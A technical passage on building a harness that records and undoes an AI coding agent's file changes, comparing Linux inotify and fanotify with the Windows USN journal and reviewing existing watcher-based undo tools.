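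| move out, different filesystem (command 6) | no, it looks like a deletion | probable match, with marks on both | probable match, with both journals |
| directory rename | yes, if the listener keeps its watches until it has paired the events | yes | yes |
| exchange of two names | no | yes | yes, as separate renames |
| new hard link, then removal of the old name | no | yes | yes |

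## Can events alone recover what was truncated, overwritten or deleted?

No event in any of the three feeds contains a file's earlier content, so a harness can't recover it from events alone. The harness can rebuild the names and nesting of a deleted directory tree, and it can sometimes copy a deleted file that a program still has open. fanotify's permission events make a program wait while a listener decides whether to allow an operation. The listener can copy the old content during that wait, but deletions and renames don't produce permission events.

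### Two possible versions of notes.md

Take two possible versions of `notes.md`, shortened to one line for the example:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Text | `Ship on Monday` | `Ship on Friday` |
| Size before | 15 bytes | 15 bytes |
| Command | `truncate -s 0 notes.md` | `truncate -s 0 notes.md` |
| inotify events | `IN_MODIFY`, `IN_CLOSE_WRITE` | `IN_MODIFY`, `IN_CLOSE_WRITE` |
| Size afterwards | 0 | 0 |

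A recovery program that has only the events and the present state of the workspace gets the same input in both cases. Whatever its algorithm, it must therefore give the same answer, which is wrong in at least one case. Adding the old file size wouldn't be enough to recover the contents, because there are about 10^36 possible files of 15 bytes.

The lost text may still exist somewhere else. If the agent read `notes.md` earlier in the session, the harness's log of tool calls may contain a copy, but recovering it from there requires more than the change feed. Microsoft acknowledges that the Windows journal also doesn't hold enough information to reverse a change.

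The argument applies only to changes that destroy content. If the agent runs `echo done >> notes.md`, the old text is still in the file, and the harness can restore it by truncating the file to its old length. The harness needs to know that length, which no event contains, and needs evidence that the program only appended. Linux events don't provide this evidence. The Windows journal comes closer, because an append normally sets the extend flag without the overwrite or truncation flags. If the harness has a stored hash of the old file, it can truncate a copy to the old length and check that the hash matches.

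### Truncating notes.md

Command 4 of the test script empties `notes.md`. Linux man-pages gives both `write` and `truncate` as examples of calls that produce `IN_MODIFY`, so inotify can report overwriting a file and emptying it with the same event. The table compares four changes to a 12,000-byte `notes.md`. The Windows column shows the flags in the closing record, assuming programs make equivalent changes on Windows.

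| Change | inotify | Windows journal | Size afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `truncate -s 0 notes.md` | `IN_MODIFY`, `IN_CLOSE_WRITE` | truncation, close | 0 |
| `echo done > notes.md` | the same | truncation, extend, close | 5 |
| `echo done >> notes.md` | the same | extend, close | 12,005 |
| a program overwrites the first word in place | the same | overwrite, close | 12,000 |

fanotify has the same limitation as inotify, because `FAN_MODIFY` doesn't distinguish a truncation from a write.

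The Windows truncation flag shows that a program shortened the file, but not by how much. A journal record has no field for the file's size. The reason flags are the same whether an agent removes the last byte of `notes.md` or all 12,000.

### What the size afterwards shows

A listener can look up a file's size after reading an event, but this reveals little without the earlier size. An empty `notes.md` may have been empty before, since truncating an empty file normally produces the same events as truncating one with content.

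If the harness stored the earlier size, it can draw some conclusions:

| Size afterwards | What the harness can infer | What it can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| smaller | the file has lost at least the difference in bytes | whether the remaining bytes are the original ones |
| the same | nothing about the content | whether a program rewrote none, some or all of it |
| larger | a program added bytes | whether the earlier bytes are intact |

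A file's size after a change doesn't show how much of the old text survives. If `notes.md` has 5 bytes afterwards, they may be the first 5 bytes of the old text, left by `truncate -s 5`, or the newly written word `done` and a line break. The size can also be unchanged when all the text is gone. If an agent runs `truncate -s 0 notes.md` and then `truncate -s 12000 notes.md` on a 12,000-byte file, the file returns to its old size but contains only zero bytes.

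The listener may also record a size of 0 during an ordinary save, because many editors empty the file before writing the new text. It should therefore wait for the close event before checking the size.

### Deleting the directory old

Command 5 runs `rm -r old`. `rm` has to delete `v1.py` first, because the kernel removes only empty directories. In this table, H1, H3 and H5 stand for real file handles, and the fanotify listener uses a filesystem mark with `FAN_REPORT_TARGET_FID`:

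| Deleted | inotify | fanotify | Windows journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| `v1.py` | `IN_DELETE` with `wd` 3 and the name `v1.py` | `FAN_DELETE` with parent H3, name `v1.py`, own handle H5 | deletion of 403, `v1.py`, parent 402 |
| `old` | `IN_DELETE_SELF` and `IN_IGNORED` with `wd` 3; `IN_DELETE` and `IN_ISDIR` with `wd` 1 and the name `old` | `FAN_DELETE` and `FAN_ONDIR` with parent H1, name `old`, own handle H3 | deletion of 402, `old`, parent 311 |

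All three feeds report both names. For a deeper tree, the events arrive from the bottom up, so a harness that reads them in reverse gets each directory before its contents, which is the order it needs to recreate them with `mkdir`.

With fanotify, as with the Windows journal, the harness can work out the nesting without a table of the deleted directories. The event for `v1.py` lists H3 as the file's parent, and the next event shows that H3 was `old`.

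The names are most of what a harness can rebuild:

| Property of the deleted tree | inotify | fanotify | Windows journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| names and nesting | yes, with the table of watches | yes | yes |
| whether each item was a directory | yes | yes | yes, from its attributes |
| permissions and owner | no | no | no, only the index in `SecurityId` |
| original modification time | no | no | no, only the time of the deletion |
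| target of a symbolic link | no | no | no |
| content | no | no | no |

Suppose `old` had also contained a symbolic link called `latest` that pointed to `v1.py`. The Linux events for its deletion would contain the name `latest` but wouldn't show that it was a link, so a harness that recreated it from events might make an empty file. On Windows, the record's attributes should mark it as a reparse point, the NTFS feature behind symbolic links, but the record doesn't contain the link's target.

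Permissions matter most for scripts. If the harness recovers the text of a deleted `deploy.sh` from a backup but has no record that the file was executable, the restored script won't run when the user types its name. These properties take only a few bytes per file, so a listing made before the session can easily include them.

### Deleted files that are still open

A deleted file keeps its content as long as a process has it open. Suppose a development server with process ID 7310 is writing to `server.log` through file descriptor 3, and the agent runs `rm server.log`. Someone with sufficient rights over that process can still copy the text:

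```
cp /proc/7310/fd/3 recovered.log
```

This works only until the server closes the file or exits. The copy is a new file, and the server keeps writing to the deleted one.

Events can help a harness detect that a deleted file is still open. According to the Linux man-pages, inotify by default keeps reporting activity on a file after it is deleted from a watched directory. The flag `IN_EXCL_UNLINK` turns this off, so a listener used for file recovery shouldn't set it. If the listener reads `IN_MODIFY` for `server.log` after `IN_DELETE`, with no new `IN_CREATE` or `IN_MOVED_TO` in between, some process probably still has the old file open.

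fanotify can also identify a process that has the file open. An event on a deleted but open file has no parent directory, so it contains only a record for the file itself, and only if the group uses `FAN_REPORT_FID`. With administrator rights, the listener also gets the process ID, and it can look for the file under `/proc/7310/fd`.

This wouldn't recover `v1.py`, because no program had it open. A harness could open every file in the workspace before the session, so that their contents stayed readable after a deletion. It would need one descriptor per file, though, and many systems limit a process to 1,024 by default. This also wouldn't help with command 4, because `truncate` changes the inode itself, and the harness's descriptor would lead to the same empty file.

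### Copying a file when its event arrives

A listener that reacts to each event by copying the file might seem able to save the old content. For command 4, this happens:

| Step | `truncate` | Listener |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | opens `notes.md` | waits |
| 2 | cuts it to zero bytes, and the kernel queues `IN_MODIFY` | wakes up |
| 3 | closes it and exits | reads the event |
| 4 | | copies `notes.md`, which is empty |

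A faster listener wouldn't help, because the kernel queues the event after the change. For `v1.py`, the listener can't even make an empty copy, because that name no longer exists.

Subscribing to `IN_OPEN` gives the listener slightly more warning, but the program changing the file doesn't wait for the listener. When a shell runs `echo done > notes.md`, it opens the file with the `O_TRUNC` flag, so the kernel empties the file as part of opening it. The kernel queues the open event and then truncates the file within the same system call. To save the old contents, a listener would have to wake up, open the file and read all of it between those two steps.

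wingolog points to the underlying problem, which is that an inotify listener puts no back-pressure on the programs that change files. The post suggests that events should supply an open file descriptor as well as a name, as fanotify's older mode does. A descriptor would prevent the listener from opening the wrong file after a rename. It wouldn't bring back the text of `notes.md`, because it gives access to the file's present content.

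Copying a file after each change is still somewhat useful. If the agent changes `config.yml` three times, a copy made after the first change preserves the version that the second change overwrites. But the copies don't include the version from before the agent started, which is usually the one the user wants back.

### Permission events

With a fanotify permission event, the program does have to wait. The procedure for saving a file before an agent changes it is:

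1. The listener creates a notification group with the class `FAN_CLASS_CONTENT` or `FAN_CLASS_PRE_CONTENT`, and marks the agent's mount for `FAN_OPEN_PERM` events.
2. The agent's program tries to open `notes.md`. The kernel suspends the program and queues an event that contains a descriptor for the file.
3. The listener reads the old text through the descriptor and saves it.
4. The listener writes `FAN_ALLOW` to the group, and the kernel lets the program continue.

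When a program empties a file on opening it, a fanotify listener can still copy the full contents, because the current kernel code sends the permission event during the opening and truncates the file afterwards. *O_TRUNC open shouldn't fail after file truncation*, a 2009 change by Viro, established this order by moving the truncation to after the kernel has finished opening the file. fanotify was not yet part of Linux then, so its permission events have probably always come before the truncation.

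Linux man-pages lists no field for the open mode in a `FAN_OPEN_PERM` event, so an agent that only reads `notes.md` produces the same event as one that empties it. To preserve the old contents, the listener has to copy the file in both cases.

A program can also truncate a file without making an open request. On Linux, Python's `os.truncate("notes.md", 0)` does this by passing the path directly to the kernel.

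Linux 6.14 closed this gap with pre-content events, which a listener requests as `FAN_PRE_ACCESS`. Goldstein designed them for hierarchical storage managers, which keep files on slower storage and fetch the content when needed. According to a manual-page patch on LWN, the kernel creates the event before a program reads or writes part of a file. Goldstein extended the events to cover `fallocate`, and a separate commit added truncation by path and through an open descriptor.

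A listener that saves only the range given in a pre-content event can lose most of a truncated file. For a truncation, the range covers the page around the new size, because a storage manager needs only that part. If an agent cuts the 12,000-byte `notes.md` to zero, the range covers only the first page, usually 4,096 bytes, but the truncation will also delete the other 7,904. The listener should therefore copy the whole file.

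Pre-content events also help with memory-mapped writes, which ordinary Linux events don't report. When a program maps a file, the kernel sends a pre-content event covering the entire mapped range. The listener can save the content at that point, but no later event will show whether the program changed it.

The table combines these rules:

| Operation | `FAN_OPEN_PERM` | `FAN_PRE_ACCESS` |
|---|---|---|
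| `echo done > notes.md` | yes, before the truncation | only before the later write, when the file is already empty |
| `truncate -s 0 notes.md` | yes, when it opens the file | yes |
| `os.truncate("notes.md", 0)` | no | yes |
| overwriting part of a file | yes, when the program opens it | yes |
| changing a file through a mapping | yes, when the program opens it | yes, when the program maps it |
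| `rm notes.md` | no | no |
| `mv new.md notes.md` | no | no |

A listener needs both event types to cover every kind of truncation, and one `FAN_CLASS_PRE_CONTENT` group can receive both. The kernel generates pre-content events only on filesystems whose developers have enabled them, so a harness should test for them with a sample file.

Files that were already open when the listener started are another gap. A program that opened `server.log` before then can overwrite it without making a new open request. Goldstein also limited permission events for reads to files opened while a permission listener was present on the filesystem. The same restriction probably applies to pre-content events for reads and writes, because the kernel decides at open time which of these checks to skip.

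### The cost of making programs wait

Like filesystem marks, both permission classes require `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, according to Linux man-pages.

Every open on the marked mount or filesystem waits for the listener. If the listener takes 0.1 milliseconds to answer and a build opens 30,000 files one after another, the build takes 3 seconds longer. If the listener also copies each file, at perhaps 1 millisecond each, the delay is about half a minute. With a filesystem mark, the user's browser and editor would also wait. Marking a private mount that only the agent uses avoids delaying them.

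The listener doesn't have to copy a file every time a program opens it. After saving a copy of `config.yml`, it can place an ignore mask on the file to stop receiving open requests for it. By default, the kernel clears the mask when a program modifies the file, so the next open produces an event again and the listener can save the new version.

Even so, opening a file just to read it also triggers a permission event. If the agent runs `grep -r port .`, the listener has to copy every file in the workspace while `grep` waits. It could have made the same copy before the session without delaying the agent. Permission events save work mainly when the workspace is very large and the agent opens only a small part of it.

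A faulty listener can also stop other programs. The descriptor in the event is safe to use, because reading through it produces no further events. But if a single-threaded listener opens a backup file on the marked mount, the kernel suspends it until the request gets an answer that only the listener can give. The backups should therefore go to a different mount, or a different filesystem if the listener uses a filesystem mark.

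If the listener crashes, the kernel allows all waiting operations, so the agent's changes go ahead without a backup. A listener that has run out of space for backups can refuse the operation. Since Linux 6.13, a listener in the pre-content class can also choose which error the operation returns, such as `ENOSPC` for a full disk.

A permission group can't report creations, deletions or renames, because those events require file handles, which fanotify_init rejects with either permission class. The listener needs a second group for those events, with its own queue, and the events in the two queues have no common order. If the agent renames `draft.md` and then opens it under its new name, the listener may read the open request before the rename event.

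### Proposals for intercepting deletions

No current fanotify event lets a listener copy `v1.py` before `rm` deletes it. The Linux man-pages list permission events only for opening, reading and executing files, and a process can delete or rename a file without opening it.

There is a partial workaround for deletions of whole directories. `rm -r old` has to open `old` to list its contents, and a listener whose mark includes directories can receive a permission event when this happens. It could then copy everything in `old` before `rm` continues. But `ls old` produces the same event, and `rm old/v1.py` doesn't open the directory at all.

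Kernel developers have discussed intercepting changes before they happen several times. In a 2019 exchange, *fanotify and LSM path hooks*, Jan Kara was reluctant to add events that fire before a directory changes, because programs that used the existing permission events were already deadlocking systems. He understood the proposal's purpose as a journal that would record each change before it happened and survive a crash, which is close to what a record of an agent's session needs.

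In May 2022, Guowei Du submitted a patch that would add permission events for deleting files and directories. Goldstein and Kara discussed it, and Goldstein mentioned that he was working on his own "pre-modify events". But he didn't intend to make them available through fanotify, and they didn't distinguish deleting a file from deleting a directory.

By June 2024, Goldstein had a design for "pre path" events. One of them, `FAN_PATH_ACCESS`, would require a listener's permission when a program looks up a name, and would include the directory and the name. Since `rm` has to look up `v1.py` before deleting it, the listener could in principle copy the file first. The event would also interrupt every other lookup, including when a program only checks whether a file exists.

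The current kernel code for deletion still has no fanotify permission check. Before removing a file's name, though, it calls Linux's security modules, which enforce access rules inside the kernel. An administrator could use one of these modules to block the agent from deleting certain files, which would keep `v1.py` in place without a copy.

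## How can a feed be combined with a baseline to record an agent's session?

A harness can treat the change feed as just a list of paths to check, then compare the files at those paths with a baseline to find what changed. Most weaknesses of events then matter much less. Merged events do no harm, and the baseline supplies the old content. If the queue overflows, the harness compares the whole workspace with the baseline, which takes longer but finds the same differences.

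### The procedure

1. Start the feed. On Linux, the listener adds its watches or its mark and begins to read events. On Windows, the harness stores the journal's identifier and the next USN.
2. Record the baseline. The harness walks the workspace and stores each path with its type, inode or file reference number, size, permissions, owner and timestamps. For each file, it also stores a copy of the content and a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that content. For each symbolic link, it stores the target. It then reads again any file that had an event during the walk.
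3. Run the agent's command.
4. Wait until the listener has read every event from the command. On Linux, the harness creates a marker file in the workspace and waits for its event. On Windows, it queries the next USN and reads up to that point.
5. Collect the touched paths in a set, so that each appears once. If a directory appeared, moved or disappeared, add every path below it, both from the disk and from the baseline.
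6. Compare each path with the baseline: whether it exists, then its size and metadata, then its hash.
7. Look for renames among the paths that disappeared and those that appeared, by matching inode numbers or content.
8. If the queue overflowed, the journal lost records or the listener couldn't add a watch, repeat steps 6 and 7 for every path in the workspace and the baseline.
9. Save the new versions as the starting point for the next command, and keep the original baseline.

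The baseline needs separate copies of the files. Hard links would save space, but if the agent truncated `notes.md`, the baseline's version would be empty too. Some filesystems, including Btrfs, can instead clone a file, so that the original and the clone share disk space until a program changes one of them.

Linux man-pages suggests that after an overflow, a program can close its inotify instance, empty its cache and rebuild both. A harness can rebuild its table of watches this way, but it must keep the original baseline, which may hold the only copy of the files as they were before the agent changed them.

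For the test script, the comparison finds the following. The inode numbers and hashes are invented.

| Path | In the baseline | After the script | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gen/api/a.txt` | absent | empty file | created |
| `src/util.py` | inode 811, hash `c41f` | absent | renamed to `src/helpers.py` |
| `src/helpers.py` | absent | inode 811, hash `c41f` | renamed from `src/util.py` |
| `config.yml` | inode 812, 25 bytes, hash `9a07` | inode 840, 25 bytes, hash `5d2e` | replaced with different content |
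| `notes.md` | inode 813, 12,000 bytes | inode 813, 0 bytes | emptied |
| `old/v1.py` | inode 814 | absent | deleted |
| `draft.md` | inode 815 | absent | deleted or moved out |

Comparing sizes alone would miss the change to `config.yml`. To save time, a harness can skip the hash if the size, inode and timestamps all match. On Linux, the timestamps should include the change time, which programs can't set directly, unlike the modification time.

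Matching inode numbers are good evidence of a rename only if the content also matches. Linux filesystems can reuse a deleted file's inode number, so a new path with an old number and different content may be a file that the agent renamed and then edited, or an unrelated new file. A rename event in the feed distinguishes the two cases. Content alone can't distinguish identical files, such as the empty `__init__.py` files in many Python projects, but a wrong pairing does little harm because restoring either file gives the same bytes.

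### Why the feed has to start before the baseline scan

Suppose the baseline scan takes ten seconds, and the harness starts the listener only when the scan finishes. The scan copies `config.yml` in second 2, and Ana saves a new version in second 5. The listener isn't running yet, so it misses her save and the harness keeps the old copy. If the agent later changes `config.yml`, the comparison shows both edits as the agent's, and restoring the baseline removes Ana's edit as well as the agent's.

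If the listener starts first, Ana's save produces an event, and the harness copies the file again before the agent's first command. An inotify listener can add its watches and record the baseline in a single walk of the directory tree, as long as it watches each directory before it lists the files inside.

A scan without a feed can miss changes made while it runs. According to Watchman's *Query Synchronization*, part of the documentation for Meta's file-watching service, a walk through a directory tree always races with such changes. The walk observes every change made before it started, but may or may not observe later ones.

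### A workspace of 100,000 files

In a workspace of 100,000 files, one command might touch 300, editing 150 in place, creating 100, deleting 30 and renaming 20. Each renamed file has two paths, so the feed supplies 320 paths. At a few events per file, the queue receives perhaps 1,000 events, far fewer than the usual limit of 16,384.

Fifty of the 320 paths no longer exist, which leaves 270 files to read. The times below assume that looking up a path takes 10 microseconds and that reading and hashing an average file takes 0.1 milliseconds, which is roughly what a fast local disk allows.

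| | Paths to compare | Files to hash | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal case | 320 | 270 | 0.03 s |
| after an overflow, hashing only files whose metadata changed | 100,120 | 270 | 1 s |
| after an overflow, hashing every file | 100,120 | 100,070 | 11 s |

Hashing every file also finds the Windows memory-mapped writes that leave the timestamps unchanged. Hashing takes 11 seconds, which is too long to wait after every command, so a harness could do it once, at the end of the session. Recording the baseline takes at least as long, because the harness has to read every file and write the copies.

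The feed isn't always worth the trouble. By these figures, a project of 2,000 files takes about 0.02 seconds to scan for metadata changes, so a harness could scan it after every command, with no watches, queue or overflow to handle. The harness would lose the names of short-lived files, the order of changes and, where fanotify is available, the process IDs, but none of these is essential for restoring files.

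### Watchman

Programs that need to know which files changed, such as build tools and version control systems, can query Watchman instead of scanning the disk themselves. Watchman's *clock* command returns a value, called a clock, that marks a point in the stream of changes. The program can then request all files modified since that clock, using the `since` option in Watchman's *File Queries*. A harness could store a clock before each command and run a query afterwards.

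Watchman uses marker files, which its developers call cookies, to make sure its answers are up to date. These cookies are unrelated to the cookie numbers in inotify's rename events. For each query, Watchman creates a temporary file in the watched tree, preferably inside `.git` or a similar directory so that it doesn't appear as a change to the project. It answers the query only after reading the event for that file, by which point it has processed all the earlier events.

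Before Watchman had marker files, it fell behind and often gave outdated answers when developers ran 16 or more tests in parallel from the test suite of Mercurial, a version control system. According to Watchman, marker files fixed this.

On Linux, Watchman accepts a marker file only when an event reports it directly, except during its first scan of the tree or a rescan, and a harness should do the same. A directory scan triggered by an event can find the marker while the event for an earlier change to `subdir/foo` is still in the queue. A listener that stopped there would miss the change to `subdir/foo`.

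The method also depends on the operating system delivering events in order. On macOS under heavy load, Watchman's developers have seen events from a large Git checkout arrive after the marker's event. The workaround is to wait until no events have arrived for a set period.

When the inotify queue overflows, Watchman treats every file as changed and scans the tree again, according to Watchman's *Installation*. Programs then receive reports about files that haven't changed but don't miss any that have. Each program has to act on all the false reports, which takes time, but a harness can discard them by comparing the files with its baseline.

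Watchman handles a failed watch even more strictly. Its *Troubleshooting* explains that if the kernel refuses a watch, for example because the user has reached the watch limit, all requests for every watched tree fail until someone restarts Watchman. This inconveniences developers but prevents the incomplete records that an ordinary inotify listener can produce at the same limit.

### Git's filesystem monitor

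Git normally looks up every file in the project to answer `git status`. Dropbox found that the command took over two seconds on average in its large shared repository, and that the time grew linearly with the number of files, although most developers changed only a few. The command ran 5 to 10 times faster on Linux than on macOS.

Since January 2018, the setting `core.fsmonitor` has let users connect an outside watcher such as Watchman to Git, according to GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.55.0?* (2026). Git passes the watcher a token that represents the last update. In Git's example script, *fsmonitor watchman.sample*, the reply contains a new token and lists all files modified since the old one. Git then checks whether each listed file was actually modified, as the procedure above does.

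In April 2022, Git gained a built-in file system monitor for Windows and macOS. GitHub's *Improve Git monorepo performance with a file system monitor* (2022) shows `git status` times falling below one second in three large working directories. The figures cover only the search for changed files, and a harness would also need to save copies.

Linux support came only with Git 2.55, in June 2026. The Linux version uses inotify with one watch per directory, needs no special rights and is off by default for network-mounted repositories (GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.55*). Git's developers chose inotify over fanotify because fanotify requires special rights for anything beyond inode marks.

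The code in Tarjan (2026), in *[PATCH v15 08/13] fsmonitor*, dates from April, so the release may differ in details. When the monitor finds a new directory, it adds a watch, scans the directory and reports every file inside as changed. It shuts down if:

- the queue overflows
- someone unmounts the filesystem
- a directory's `IN_MOVED_FROM` event still has no partner after about a second.

Git starts the monitor again when a command needs it, according to Git's manual. The new monitor has no record of earlier changes, so Git has to check the whole working directory. If an agent runs `mv src /tmp/`, the next `git status` may therefore be slow, but its output should still be correct.

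The April code may handle renames within the workspace less well. After `mv src lib`, it replaces the watch on the renamed directory but seems to keep the old paths in its table for subdirectories it already watches. A later change in `lib/api` could then appear under `src/api`. This case is worth testing before building on the Linux monitor.

Git's monitor can't serve as a record of an agent's session by itself, because it keeps only a list of recently changed paths.

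### When programs miss the overflow event

A full scan helps only if the program detects that it needs one. Google's build tool Bazel treats everything as modified after an overflow, according to VirtusLab's *Filesystem Watching*. Meta's build tool Buck2, in its default configuration, didn't act on its file-watching library's signals to rescan, so its cached view of the files could become wrong, as bvinc reported in *Rescan events from the notify crate are not being handled*.

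The file synchroniser Syncthing uses a different library. In the forum thread *[Linux] Are periodic full rescans really needed when FS watcher is enabled?*, a Syncthing developer thought that this library drops inotify's overflow events. Syncthing also scans everything periodically, which limits the effect of any lost events.

### Agent tools built on file watchers

Several small tools use file watchers to undo an agent's changes. They need no special handling for shell commands, because a watcher reports a change whether it came from an edit tool, `sed` or a build script.

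ctrlz works with any agent and stores its snapshots in Git. Its undo command brings back deleted files and removes new ones, and takes a snapshot first, so the user can undo the undo. walkback has a mode that takes a snapshot and then watches the filesystem. Salvager saves every revision of each file as the user and the agent work. A watcher that copies files only when they change would lose the version from before the first change, so a tool of this kind also needs an initial snapshot.

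A Hacker News post, *Show HN*, introduces `unf`, which uses inotify on Linux. When a file changes, `unf` hashes it and stores the content if it doesn't already have a copy. It skips binary files and anything listed in `.gitignore`. This keeps the store small, but projects usually list files such as `.env`, which holds passwords and local settings, in `.gitignore`, so the user may have no other copy of them.

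agent-undo also tries to identify the agent, either through hooks in Claude Code or by starting the agent itself with `au exec --agent`. An ordinary watcher receives no process IDs, so the labels presumably depend on which session was active at the time. Ana's edits during a session could then carry the agent's name.

These tools are hardest to judge on how they handle overflow. Hoody's *SDK skill · watch namespace* documents a service that passes inotify's overflow event on to its clients, so they can scan again when it occurs. For the other tools, the safest way to find out is to lower inotify's queue limit, restart the tool, delete a few thousand files and check whether the tool restores all of them.

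Researchers working on undo for agents have mostly chosen methods that don't use a watcher:

- *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose log of tool operations can't capture the side effects of commands such as `npm install`. OpenDev therefore also adds the whole project to a shadow Git repository at every step that modifies files.
- *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a filesystem that stores the changes from each command separately. When a program opens a file for writing after a new snapshot, YoloFS creates another file and leaves the earlier version alone. No queue can overflow, but the workspace has to be on that filesystem.
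- *AgentRewind* (2026) takes snapshots of the workspace. They don't include empty directories or any permission bits except the executable one. Git has the same two limits, so a harness that stores its baseline in Git needs a separate list of directories and permissions.

Some small tools avoid watchers too. doover saves the affected files before a destructive command runs. undo records changes made through calls to the standard C library, so it misses programs that don't use it, such as those written in Go. unedit requires the user to save a snapshot before handing over to an agent, so that protection doesn't depend on a background program that may not have been running. Relying on a watcher alone does carry that risk, but if there is also a baseline and the listener fails to start, the user has to run a full scan but still has the old files.

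### What the combination misses

The comparison with the baseline misses a script that an agent creates, runs and deletes within one command. If the feed reported the script's name, the harness should keep its path in the record, labeled as a temporary file.

The comparison also shows only the result of each command. If `build.py` writes `config.yml` three times, the harness has only the version from before the command and the last one. If an agent turns off a security setting, runs a test and restores the setting, all in one command, the hashes match and the comparison reports no change. The event still shows that something touched the file, which a reviewer may want to know, so the record should include touched files even if their content is the same as before the command.

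Undo is hardest when the agent shares its working copy with other writers. If Ana and the agent both change `config.yml` during the same command, restoring the old version removes both edits. With fanotify's process IDs, the harness can find files with more than one writer and prompt Ana before restoring them, but the IDs don't show which lines each writer changed.

### Choosing an interface

| Setting | Feed | Rights needed | Reasons for a full scan | Main weakness |
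|---|---|---|---|---|
| unprivileged tool on a Linux laptop | inotify, with one watch per directory | the user's own | overflow event, failed watch | no attribution |
| Linux host running agents in containers | fanotify filesystem mark, placed from the host | administrator | overflow event | events from the whole filesystem |
| Windows workstation | USN journal, read by a small service | administrator, to install the service | new journal identifier, trimmed records | no attribution |

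The baseline is the same in all three settings, except that Windows uses file reference numbers instead of inode numbers. On a Windows machine where the user can't install a service, the harness can use `ReadDirectoryChangesW` and scan the whole workspace whenever the buffer overflows.
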